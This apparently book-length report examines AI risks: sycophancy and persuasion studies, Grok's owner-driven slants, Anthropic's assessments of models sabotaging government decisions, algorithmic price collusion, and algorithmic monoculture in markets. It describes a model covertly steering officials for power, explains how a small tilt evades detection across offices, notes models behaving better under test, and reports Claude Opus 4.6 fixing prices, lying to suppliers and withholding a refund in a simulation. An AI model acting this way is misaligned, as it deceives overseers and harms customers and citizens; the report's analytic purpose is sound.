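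### What flattery does to judgment

In a 2025 preprint, Myra Cheng and co-authors found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They rated those answers as better and trusted the model more, so a developer who trained on their ratings would get a more flattering model.

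Steve Rathje and co-authors found a similar effect on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. A brief conversation with a flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged their views had the opposite effect. Participants considered the flattering chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased. If a ministry asks its staff whether their AI adviser seems fair, their answers may therefore mostly reflect how often the adviser agrees with them.

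Flattery can also mislead someone who only asks for facts. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about numbers with help from an AI system. An ordinary language model hindered their discovery of the rule and raised their confidence about as much as one instructed to flatter. People who instead saw examples chosen at random from those that fit the true rule discovered it about five times as often.

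Suppose a minister suspects that most benefit fraud involves landlords and asks a model for cases. If the model picks cases that fit her theory, every one may be real, and she will grow more certain with each. A random sample of fraud cases could have shown her that she was wrong.

The participants in these studies were members of the public in short conversations, whereas a minister also hears from colleagues, critics and an opposition party. Flattery of ministers predates AI, and many countries protect civil servants from political dismissal partly so that they can give unwelcome advice. Training a model on user approval penalises it for giving such advice.

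### Advice with a slant

A model can also push everyone in the same direction. Maurice Jakesch and co-authors tested this in 2023 with GPT-3, now a very old model. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some participants used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. These participants were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side as people who wrote without help. Their answers to a later survey had shifted the same way, and most did not notice the slant.

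People might accept suggested text to save effort, but that does not explain why their survey answers changed. Sterling Williams-Ceci and co-authors later found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people writing about other social issues. Warning participants about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect.

An AI can also steer people by persuading them openly. Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, in a study published in *Science* in December 2025. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The persuasive models worked largely by filling their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A busy official might take a large number of facts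 in a briefing as a sign of quality.

In June 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al.) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than survey answers because donating costs people money.

These studies measured how persuasive models can be when told to persuade. They do not show how often ordinary advice is slanted, or how well persuasion works on an official who hears opposing arguments soon afterward.

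### When the owner changes the model

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers questions publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and began publishing those instructions.

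That July, Grok praised Hitler after xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company apologised and blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours. Days later, users found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive topics, and xAI changed the instructions again.

Users noticed these failures because they were grotesque. The *New York Times* looked for subtler changes by asking Grok the same political questions under successive versions of its instructions. It reported in September 2025 that xAI's updates had moved more than half the answers to the right by 11 July. Readers may disagree about which answers were fairer, but someone at xAI had changed what a widely used source of information told people about politics, without retraining the model.

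xAI probably did not want Grok to write the Hitler posts, so Grok was misaligned even with its owner. A deliberately slanted model, by contrast, would do what its owner intended while misleading the agency that relied on it. None of the incidents is known to have affected an official decision. But six days after the Hitler posts, the US defence department announced a contract with xAI worth up to US$200 million, alongside similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

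### Hidden objectives in government

An AI adviser with a hidden objective would steer officials without its owner intending it to. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, considers this possibility for the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 and calls it "decision sabotage within major governments". Anthropic (2025) listed the same risk in a pilot report the previous October.

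In this scenario, officials rely on a model for much of the information and many of the ideas that reach important decision-makers. The model uses that position to influence government actions so that it gains more access or power, or to serve some other interest of its own. Anthropic expects that the model would need many interactions with decision-makers and their advisers, and would have to be somewhat strategic about what it showed them, without becoming obvious enough to cause concern. It believes that, after the use of AI inside leading AI companies, governments account for a large majority of the remaining risk of catastrophic sabotage.

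Three things reduce this risk, according to Anthropic:

| Mitigating factor | Strength | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No consistent propensity | Strong | Tests found no lasting goals that would lead Claude to sabotage decisions, and success would require frequent action in many settings |
| Restricted affordances (limited access and powers) | Moderate | Governments adopt new technology cautiously, and AI models lack a reputation for high reliability |
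| Monitoring | Weak | Anthropic can monitor outside customers much less than its own staff, though customers might notice strange reasoning or advice |

The argument depends mostly on the first factor. Some of the evidence comes from attempts to create misaligned models on purpose. Researchers at Anthropic had to use heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden objective, then train it intensively again to stop it from readily confessing. A model is therefore unlikely to acquire a well-concealed goal through a small accident in training. However, the models in these studies were mostly older and less capable than Opus 4.6.

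The evidence is weaker for governments. Anthropic bases its view that Claude would behave the same way in government work partly on "a few very lightweight assessments". It also sees too little of how governments use Claude to test it under realistic conditions, and acknowledges that it therefore cannot fully rule out behaviour planted in the model by an adversary. It has seen no successful attack of this kind and considers one unlikely.

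The second factor will weaken if governments come to rely on AI more. Anthropic's assessment assumes that no major government relies on Claude so heavily that Claude could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. The company would reconsider if it found credible evidence that a major government using Claude relied on any language model to that extent. Stating this condition in advance is good practice, but Anthropic may be slow to find out that a government has met it. Governments often keep their most important deliberations secret, and a department can gradually come to depend on AI without anyone announcing it.

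METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of the assessment. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about the tests for misalignment. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed and suspected that there was more.

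METR was also more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This record is reasonable evidence against dramatic sabotage, such as an attack on a computer network, but much weaker evidence against slanted advice, because a minister who receives a slightly one-sided briefing will not report an incident.

### Why Anthropic's risk rating rose

Anthropic's reports on later models rated the risk higher, but not because of any finding about government advice. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, covers Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model available to only a small group of outside customers. The company therefore left out every risk that depended on outside use, including sabotage of government decisions, so the omission is not evidence that the risk of such sabotage had fallen.

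Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, yet rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and people supervise it less.

In August, Anthropic published a report on all its models, including one it used only internally. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a blog post that reconstructs the report's argument, the report included the government scenario again, under the name "undermining decisions within major governments". Anthropic argued that outside use poses less risk because customers use its models less heavily and more cautiously than its own staff do.

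Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as thezvi (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because recent cybersecurity incidents, in which AI agents took unauthorised actions, had made it less certain. Neither rating has a strict definition, so the change is better read as a loss of confidence than as a measured increase in danger. thezvi leaned towards "medium" and doubted that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, since the company had discovered some of its own models' intrusions only when reviewing old tests.

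The August assessment's central claim, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, is that models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If this is true, a lack of evidence of sabotage is reassuring. This reasoning works best for actions that are clearly wrong when somebody sees them, such as disabling a security system. It works less well for advice, because a briefing that omits a relevant study looks the same whether the cause is a hidden goal, a weak search or a tight word limit. The model's written reasoning might reveal the cause, but it can also leave out what influenced the answer.

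### How a small tilt stays hidden

Suppose a government makes 1,000 close decisions a year, and officials would normally approve half of them. If an AI adviser tilts its advice so that officials approve 55%, they will approve 50 more on average. The number of approvals would also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. The increase is about three standard deviations, so an analyst with all 1,000 records would have a good chance of noticing it.

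Now suppose that 20 separate offices each make 50 of these decisions. The tilt changes 2.5 decisions per office, while the standard deviation is about 3.5. An office that approves 28 cases when it would normally approve 25 has no reason to suspect anything. In general, for n close decisions and a tilt of d, the effect measured in standard deviations is about

2 × d × √n,

so an office with a quarter as many decisions sees only half as strong a signal. Each office would find its own figures normal, although the same model had tilted all of them in the same direction.

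If the analyst knew that the normal approval rate was exactly 50%, she would need about 780 close decisions for an 80% chance of detecting the tilt at the usual 5% significance level. In practice she would not know the normal rate. If she estimated it from similar offices that did not use the model, she would need about 1,560 close decisions from each group. She would also have to identify the close decisions, since clear-cut cases would dilute the effect.

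She also might not know what kind of slant to look for. If she checked for 20 kinds, such as a preference for large firms or for one region, about one would look significant by chance. She could require a difference of about three standard deviations to avoid false alarms, but then she would detect the real tilt in a sample of 1,000 decisions only slightly more than half the time.

Sycophancy might not show up in the overall approval rate. If half of the officials lean towards approving close cases and half lean towards refusing them, a model that strengthens each official's leaning leaves the approval rate for those cases at 50%. But the decisions then depend more on which official gets the case and less on its merits.

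An auditor can test a model in a way that no ministry could test a human adviser, by giving it the same case thousands of times and changing only the name of the company that would benefit. A consistent preference of five percentage points would show up within hours. But the auditor has to guess which detail to vary, and the model has to behave the same way in the test as it does at work, which is the assumption that METR questioned.

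### Whose values does a government buy?

An adviser can influence policy even if it has no hidden objective and nobody has slanted it on purpose. Suppose a benefits agency asks a model how much hardship it should accept to prevent fraud. If the law leaves this open and the minister has given no instructions, the answer will depend largely on how the developer trained the model. Voters can remove the minister but not the developer. Critics therefore claim that when a government buys a leading model, it transfers authority over values from elected officials to a company.

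Anthropic's definition of misalignment risk lends this claim some support. It covers any action by a model that goes against Claude's constitution, the company's public statement of how the model should behave, or that is otherwise self-evidently undesirable. An adviser that nudged officials towards the values in that document would probably not count as a misalignment risk. The definition also excludes intentional misuse, so the assessment would not cover a company that deliberately slanted its model. These limits are sensible for a report about AI acting on its own, but they mean that a government cannot learn from a good rating whether the model shares its priorities.

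Elected officials have always depended on people nobody elected. Civil servants draft the options, consultants recommend reforms, and economists decide how much weight a forecast gives to future generations. A minister can also instruct a model more precisely than she can instruct a department. But human advisers from different backgrounds disagree, and their disagreement shows the minister that she has a choice to make. If every department uses the same model, the departments may all present the same trade-off as settled.

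Governments can also bargain with developers. In July 2025, the US president ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers also make special versions for governments, such as Claude Gov, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses separately.

In February 2026, Anthropic and the US government clashed over whether a developer could limit how an elected government used its product. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court. A buyer as large as the US government can resist a developer's rules by turning to one of several rival suppliers, but a small country or a city council has much less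 leverage.

Developers also have power because they control access to their models. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* argues that AI companies make decisions with serious consequences for democracy without clear rules or democratic accountability. It also argues that a state is not fully sovereign if it needs privileged access to an American company's systems to defend its own digital infrastructure. A government in that position would find it hard to object to the model's values.

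Officials still hold legal authority, because they sign the decisions and can ignore the advice. The claim that authority has moved to developers is more convincing as a description of influence over questions that officials leave open. The fight over surveillance and weapons concerned restrictions that both sides could read, but no contract states how a model should weigh a family's hardship against the risk of fraud, and the minister may not realise that the model has weighed them. She could take back some of that influence by writing down how she wants officials to make the trade-off, which would also give auditors a standard for testing the model.

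## Do AI systems learn to collude on prices?

Many sellers now let software set their prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, which found that over a third of vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing systems hold prices above the competitive level without being told to. Each system may be doing just what its owner wants, while customers lose the lower prices that competition should give them.

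### How rivals keep prices high without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If both charge a high price, they split a weekly profit of 100. Either could charge slightly less and take almost all the customers, but the other would then cut its own price, and both might make no profit. If the fear of a price war keeps both prices high, the owners are colluding tacitly, even if they have never spoken.

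Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a firm values future profits. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar of profit in the next period is worth to the firm today. Let D be one firm's profit in the period when it undercuts, M its profit in each period of collusion, and N its profit in each period of competition. Colluding forever is worth M/(1 − δ). Undercutting once and then competing forever is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least as profitable when

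δ ≥ (D − M) / (D − N).

For the petrol stations, D = 100, M = 50 and N = 0, so δ must be at least 0.5. If four stations shared the same profit, M would be 25 and the threshold would rise to 0.75, which is one reason collusion is harder with more competitors. The formula assumes that the price war never ends. If the two stations went back to high prices after two weeks, a station would lose less by undercutting, and δ would have to be at least about 0.62.

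Software can help to meet this condition. A station that checks its rival's price every few minutes can respond before the rival has gained much from a cut, and most firms value a profit in ten minutes about as much as one now. But a high discount factor only makes collusion possible. Competing is also a stable outcome, and the formula does not determine which one two pricing algorithms will reach.

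### What simple pricing algorithms learned

Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Q-learning is a simple method of learning from rewards by trial and error. Each algorithm chose from 15 prices and remembered only both firms' prices from the previous period, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each price in each situation, it stored a Q-value, which estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation. This made 225 × 15 = 3,375 Q-values per algorithm.

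In every period, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It finds the part of the table that matches the last two prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest Q-value, but sometimes picks a price at random to gather information. It chooses entirely at random at first and does so less and less often.
3. It records its profit and the rival's new price.
4. It updates the Q-value it has just used:

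new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the new situation).

Here α is the learning rate. If the old Q-value is 5, the profit is 0.30, the highest Q-value in the new situation is 5.6, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, the new Q-value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.6), or about 5.09. The algorithm is now slightly more likely to charge that price again. Because the formula includes the value of the next situation, the algorithm can learn to avoid a price cut that raises profit today but lowers it later.

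Calvano and colleagues measured collusion with an index called the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit gain is 0% when the two firms compete fully and 100% when they earn as much as a single owner of both would. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the combination studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

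High profits do not prove collusion, because badly trained algorithms might fail to discover that a price cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the algorithms had settled, then forced one to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, mostly within five to seven periods. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13%, whatever the size of the original cut. In more than 95% of cases, this punishment made undercutting unprofitable.

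The algorithms also competed when theory predicts that they should. In this market, the threat of an endless price war can sustain full collusion only if the discount factor is at least about 0.4. When Calvano and colleagues lowered it to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the limited choice of prices could account for up to 12 points of that. Algorithms without memory, which could not punish a rival, also set prices close to the competitive level.

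### Language models as price-setters

Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms in a simulated market over 300 periods. Each agent received both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, and could write notes for its next turn. It was not told how demand worked or that its rival was also a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they collude.

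Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One version warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The other suggested trying aggressive options and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level under both, but were much higher under the first. A shopkeeper could write either version without thinking about collusion. Asking the model whether it would collude may not reveal this risk, since GPT-4 responded to Fish and colleagues that it would not lead a seller to collude.

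The table compares these results with Q-learning. The percentages for language models come from applying the profit-gain formula to the average profits that Fish and colleagues report. The first GPT-4 row is an exception because they describe those profits only as close to the monopoly level.

| Price-setter | Length of run | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | until behaviour settled | 85% |
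| GPT-4, profitability version | 300 periods | close to 100% |
| GPT-4, undercutting version | 300 periods | 55% |
| GPT-4, undercutting version, earlier profits preferred | 300 periods | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, profitability version | 300 periods | 43% |

Fish and colleagues ran the GPT-5.2 test in February 2026 to check whether a much more capable model would still keep prices high. It did, but not as high as GPT-4 had with the same instructions. The later agents also stored their notes differently, so the change of model may not be the only reason for the difference.

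To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The written plans therefore affected prices in these runs, although written reasoning can be a poor guide to what a model is doing.

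However, the agents' punishments were weak. Under the profitability version, when one agent cut its price by ten cents, the other's next price was only about one cent lower on average. A rival who knew this might well gain by undercutting. When Fish and colleagues gave the two agents different versions, the one with the undercutting version earned more. The researchers also told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make collusion harder according to the formula above. Prices barely changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

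These results suggest that GPT-4 kept prices high more because of a general caution about price wars than because of a calculation that undercutting would be unprofitable. Fish and colleagues do not know what in its training produced this caution. If many shops use the same model, their agents could all start with the same caution, so they would not need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn to coordinate.

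Language models may also avoid competition by selling different products. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models had several products to sell and divided the markets among themselves without communicating.

### Collusion among trading algorithms

Financial traders face a similar choice when they know something about an asset's value that the market does not. A trader who buys a lot on good news pushes the price up and reveals the news. If all the informed traders buy cautiously, the price moves less and they share a larger profit, but each could earn more in the short run by buying aggressively. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced these informed traders with Q-learning algorithms in a simulated market and found two ways the algorithms come to trade cautiously.

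When there is little random trading and many investors ignore short-term news, past prices are a fairly reliable sign of whether everyone has traded cautiously. The algorithms learn to trade aggressively after a large price movement and then return to caution. This resembles the price war between petrol stations, and Dou and colleagues call it collusion through "artificial intelligence".

In noisier markets, the algorithms cannot tell from the price who has traded aggressively. They still come to trade cautiously because of a learning error, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose an aggressive trade earns 30 half the time and loses 10 otherwise, for an average of 10, while a cautious trade always earns 8. An algorithm that has bad luck with the aggressive trade underestimates its value and stops using it, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate.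 An algorithm that has good luck keeps using the aggressive trade until it hits a run of losses, and may then drop it too. Both algorithms drift towards caution, and their joint profits rise because neither is competing hard.

Either way, prices reflect less of what informed traders know, and other investors pay for the extra profit. An authority could try to stop the first kind of collusion by adding noise that makes it harder for algorithms to monitor one another, but that noise would encourage the second kind.

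In a March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues describe their study as a qualitative proof of concept. All their algorithms were identical, which makes collusion easier, though they say collusion doesn't strictly require this. They acknowledge that a better algorithm could break up the collusion that comes from learning errors. But they doubt that a trader would introduce one, because rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. That argument is hard to reconcile with how much trading firms spend to get ahead of one another. If many traders use similar models, they may make the same mistakes at the same time, which could contribute to herding and crashes.

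### Prices at German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities. In a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Stephanie Assad and co-authors used these records to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017.

Assad and co-authors did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed at about the same time. Stations that expected to raise their margins might have been more likely to buy the software. To reduce this problem, the researchers used how widely a station's brand had adopted the software to predict whether the station would, since head offices often make that decision.

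A 2020 version of the paper estimated that adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 9% at petrol stations with local competitors but not at stations without any. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted but rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, as one would expect if the algorithms needed time to learn. A 28% rise in a margin of 8 cents a litre is about 2 cents, which drivers would hardly notice, but it adds up over millions of sales.

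The comparison with isolated stations is persuasive. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. But the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour and never saw the code. A head office that bought software might have changed its pricing policy in other ways at the same time. Margins could have risen because the algorithms learned to punish price cuts, or because they followed a simple rule of matching the competitor's price, which leaves the competitor little reason to cut it.

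Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Adams and co-authors, who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. These firms may differ from others in many ways, so the study is weaker evidence of collusion than the German one.

### RealPage and the rents of competing landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage. They alleged that competing landlords gave it private information about their leases and that its software used this information to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

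This case differs from Calvano's experiment, in which independent algorithms saw only each other's prices. RealPage was an intermediary with access to private data from many competing landlords. It could have influenced rents even if its software had never learned to punish price cuts. A human consultant who advised every landlord in a city, using all their records, could do the same.

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimate that rent-setting software adds about US$25 a month to the rent of each apartment priced with it. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated an average of US$70. Both figures depend on assumptions about what landlords would have charged without the software. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that the software made rents respond faster to market conditions, so landlords who used it cut rents more readily in a downturn.

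In November 2025, RealPage and the Department of Justice proposed a settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. RealPage agreed not to use competitors' current private data when recommending rents, to train its models on such data only once it was at least a year old, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms restrict information sharing, so they would not address two landlords whose separate algorithms learned from public listings to keep rents high.

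### Price-fixing in a simulated vending business

Collusion is much easier for agents that can write to each other. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and emails suppliers. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run rival machines and can email one another.

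In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its competitors to fix prices, with standard items at US$2.50. The model also promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay, and it lied to suppliers to get better terms. Prosecutors would have had a straightforward case against human managers who fixed prices by email in this way.

The instructions told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it showed signs of recognising that the business was simulated. It might have behaved better with real customers or an instruction to obey the law. Still, owners tell their staff to make as much money as possible and expect them to understand that this does not include forming a cartel. Fish and colleagues deliberately prevented their agents from communicating, and they note that collusion might therefore be worse in real markets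 than in their experiment.

### Could this happen in real markets?

Sceptics object that algorithms like those in Calvano's experiment learn too slowly to matter. With typical settings, the algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take around 590 days if they changed prices once a minute and 97 years if they changed them once an hour. Costs and competitors would change many times before then.

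Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the algorithms settle, and that firms can train algorithms in a simulation before using them. But training against one rival does not carry over well to another. When the researchers paired trained algorithms with new rivals, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

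Newer pricing algorithms can learn to collude faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that one kind could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about 35 days at one price a minute. But the algorithms learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations, so faster learning did not reliably produce stable collusion. Language models avoid the delay because their developers have already trained them.

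Another objection is that the simulated markets are too simple. Calvano and colleagues tested several complications one at a time. Unequal costs and unpredictable demand reduced collusion only moderately, but a competitor that entered and left at random cut the profit gain below 60% and made undercutting profitable in a sizeable share of cases. They did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs. In a real market, a petrol station might cut its price because it has found a cheaper supplier, and its rival would have to guess whether to treat that as cheating.

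Fish and colleagues also cite research suggesting that competitors can easily exploit the older algorithms. Calvano and colleagues found little scope for this once training was complete, but left open whether a clever rival could exploit an algorithm that was still learning. A firm that lost money for months during training would probably switch the algorithm off.

The laboratory evidence that algorithms can learn to collude is strong, but nobody knows how often they do so in real markets. The German study is consistent with learned collusion but was done without access to the software. The RealPage case concerns shared data, and the vending machines were simulated. Since 2020, language models have greatly weakened the objection that algorithms learn too slowly, but the objection that the experimental markets are too tidy still stands.

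### Why competition law fits poorly

The main American law against cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European law similarly bans agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. A firm that watches its rivals' public prices and independently decides to charge a high price breaks neither rule. Investigators therefore look for messages, meetings or other evidence of a shared plan, but algorithms that learn by trial and error leave no such evidence.

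Calvano and colleagues argue that authorities have been lenient about tacit collusion partly because they thought people could rarely coordinate prices without talking. If algorithms can do so more easily, that leniency may let too much collusion go unpunished.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, questions how there can be collusion if, as Dou and colleagues write, the algorithms have no agreement, communication or intent. The objection has some force in law, because punishing a firm usually requires showing that it did something wrong. It has less force in economics, since customers pay the same high price whether or not anyone planned it. The harder legal problem is what a court should order the firm to do, because responding to competitors' prices is an ordinary part of competition and a judge cannot easily tell a firm to ignore them.

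Existing law covers people who agree on prices and use software to carry out the plan. In 2015, David Topkins, an online seller, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing poster prices on Amazon with the help of algorithms. It is less clearly illegal for competitors to use the same supplier's pricing software. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. It held that the licences did not in themselves restrain trade, and the guests who sued no longer claimed on appeal that the hotels had agreed with one another.

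Some states have responded with new laws. Since December 2025, New York has restricted software that coordinates rents among landlords. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to follow the algorithm's recommendations. The law also makes lawsuits over such conduct harder to dismiss early. But it requires conspiracy or coercion, so it would probably not cover two shopkeepers who each asked a language model to maximise profit and never contacted one another.

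Prosecutors are also warning firms not to blame their software. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the Department of Justice: "'The model did it' is not compliance." To follow this advice, a firm would need to understand its pricing system, and the experiments with instructions show that this could be hard. An owner who told the model to put less weight on future profits, hoping to make it compete harder, might see no change in its prices.

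Calvano and colleagues point out that regulators could demand a copy of a pricing algorithm and test it in a simulation of the industry, which they could never do with a human manager. They could force a price cut and see whether the algorithm punished it. But to test a language model this way, they would need the exact version, instructions and stored notes that the shop had used, and the developer might have withdrawn that version before the investigation began.

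## Could AI make financial markets less stable?

Trading algorithms can harm a market without colluding if they make the same mistake at the same time. A share price combines the judgments of many investors, and their errors partly cancel out when they differ. Under algorithmic monoculture, many institutions rely on the same or similar models, so their errors coincide.

### Why twenty opinions can be worth little more than one

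Suppose n funds each estimate what a share is worth. Each estimate has an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If the price is the average of the estimates, the variance of its error is

s² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r).

This comes from adding n variances of s² to n(n − 1) covariances of r × s², then dividing by n². With 20 funds, the variance is 0.05s² when r is 0 and 0.81s² when r is 0.8. In the second case, the 20 funds together are only slightly more accurate than one fund. Adding more funds barely helps, because the variance cannot fall below r × s², which is 0.8s² in this case.

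A shared model might be more accurate than the methods it replaced. But at r = 0.8, its error variance would have to be about 6% of the old level for the average of 20 funds to be as accurate as it was with independent errors. Real funds never had fully independent errors, since analysts read the same news and learn the same methods, so the actual loss of accuracy would be smaller.

### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

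*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can do harm even in calm conditions. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person, though the reasoning could also apply to lenders choosing borrowers. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked applicant still available.

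Suppose three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The firms' own evaluators rank the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| Firm's method | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

(These figures assume a standard model of ranking errors, the Mallows model, in which each pair of applicants in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm.)

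Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 6.18. They would have got 6.21 if both had kept their own evaluators. The loss falls on the firm that chooses second, because a shared ranking leaves it with the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would often have preferred someone else, and that independent first choice is better on average.

The loss here is under 1%, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best applicant first 61% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem guarantees only that the paradox occurs at some level of accuracy. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

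Monoculture can still be very bad for particular people. If five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of sound borrowers, and their errors are independent, all five will reject one sound borrower in 100,000. If they all use the same model, all five will reject one in ten.

### From a shock to a crash

In a financial market, one fund's sales push down the price of assets that other funds own, which can make those funds sell too. This doesn't happen in the hiring model, where one firm's bad choice doesn't reduce the value of anyone already hired.

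Suppose a hundred funds use the same language model to analyze the news, and it interprets a central bank's statement as a warning of higher interest rates. They all try to sell bonds within seconds. The usual buyers see heavy selling, suspect that the sellers know something, and offer to buy fewer bonds. This makes the market less liquid, meaning that a sale of a given size moves the price further. As the price falls, funds that have borrowed against their bonds must sell some to repay their lenders, which lowers the price again.

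If every 1% fall causes sales that push the price down by another k%, an initial fall of d grows to

d / (1 − k).

Suppose each 1% fall in price triggers selling that lowers the price by a further k%. An initial fall of 2% then becomes 4% when k is 0.5 and 10% when k is 0.8. If k reaches 1, the price keeps falling until new buyers arrive or the exchange stops trading. Funds that use the same model raise k because more of them sell at the same point, and falling liquidity raises it further. A fund with cash and a different model can profit by buying what the others are selling too cheaply, which lowers k, but there will be few such funds if everyone has bought the same model.

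Investors can set off this process without AI. After Israel and the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, hedge funds that had made similar bets on government bonds began to unwind them. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* reports that the funds cut their net borrowing against UK government bonds by 21%, or £19 billion. Their selling amplified the rise in UK borrowing costs, although the market kept working.

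### The flash crash of 2010

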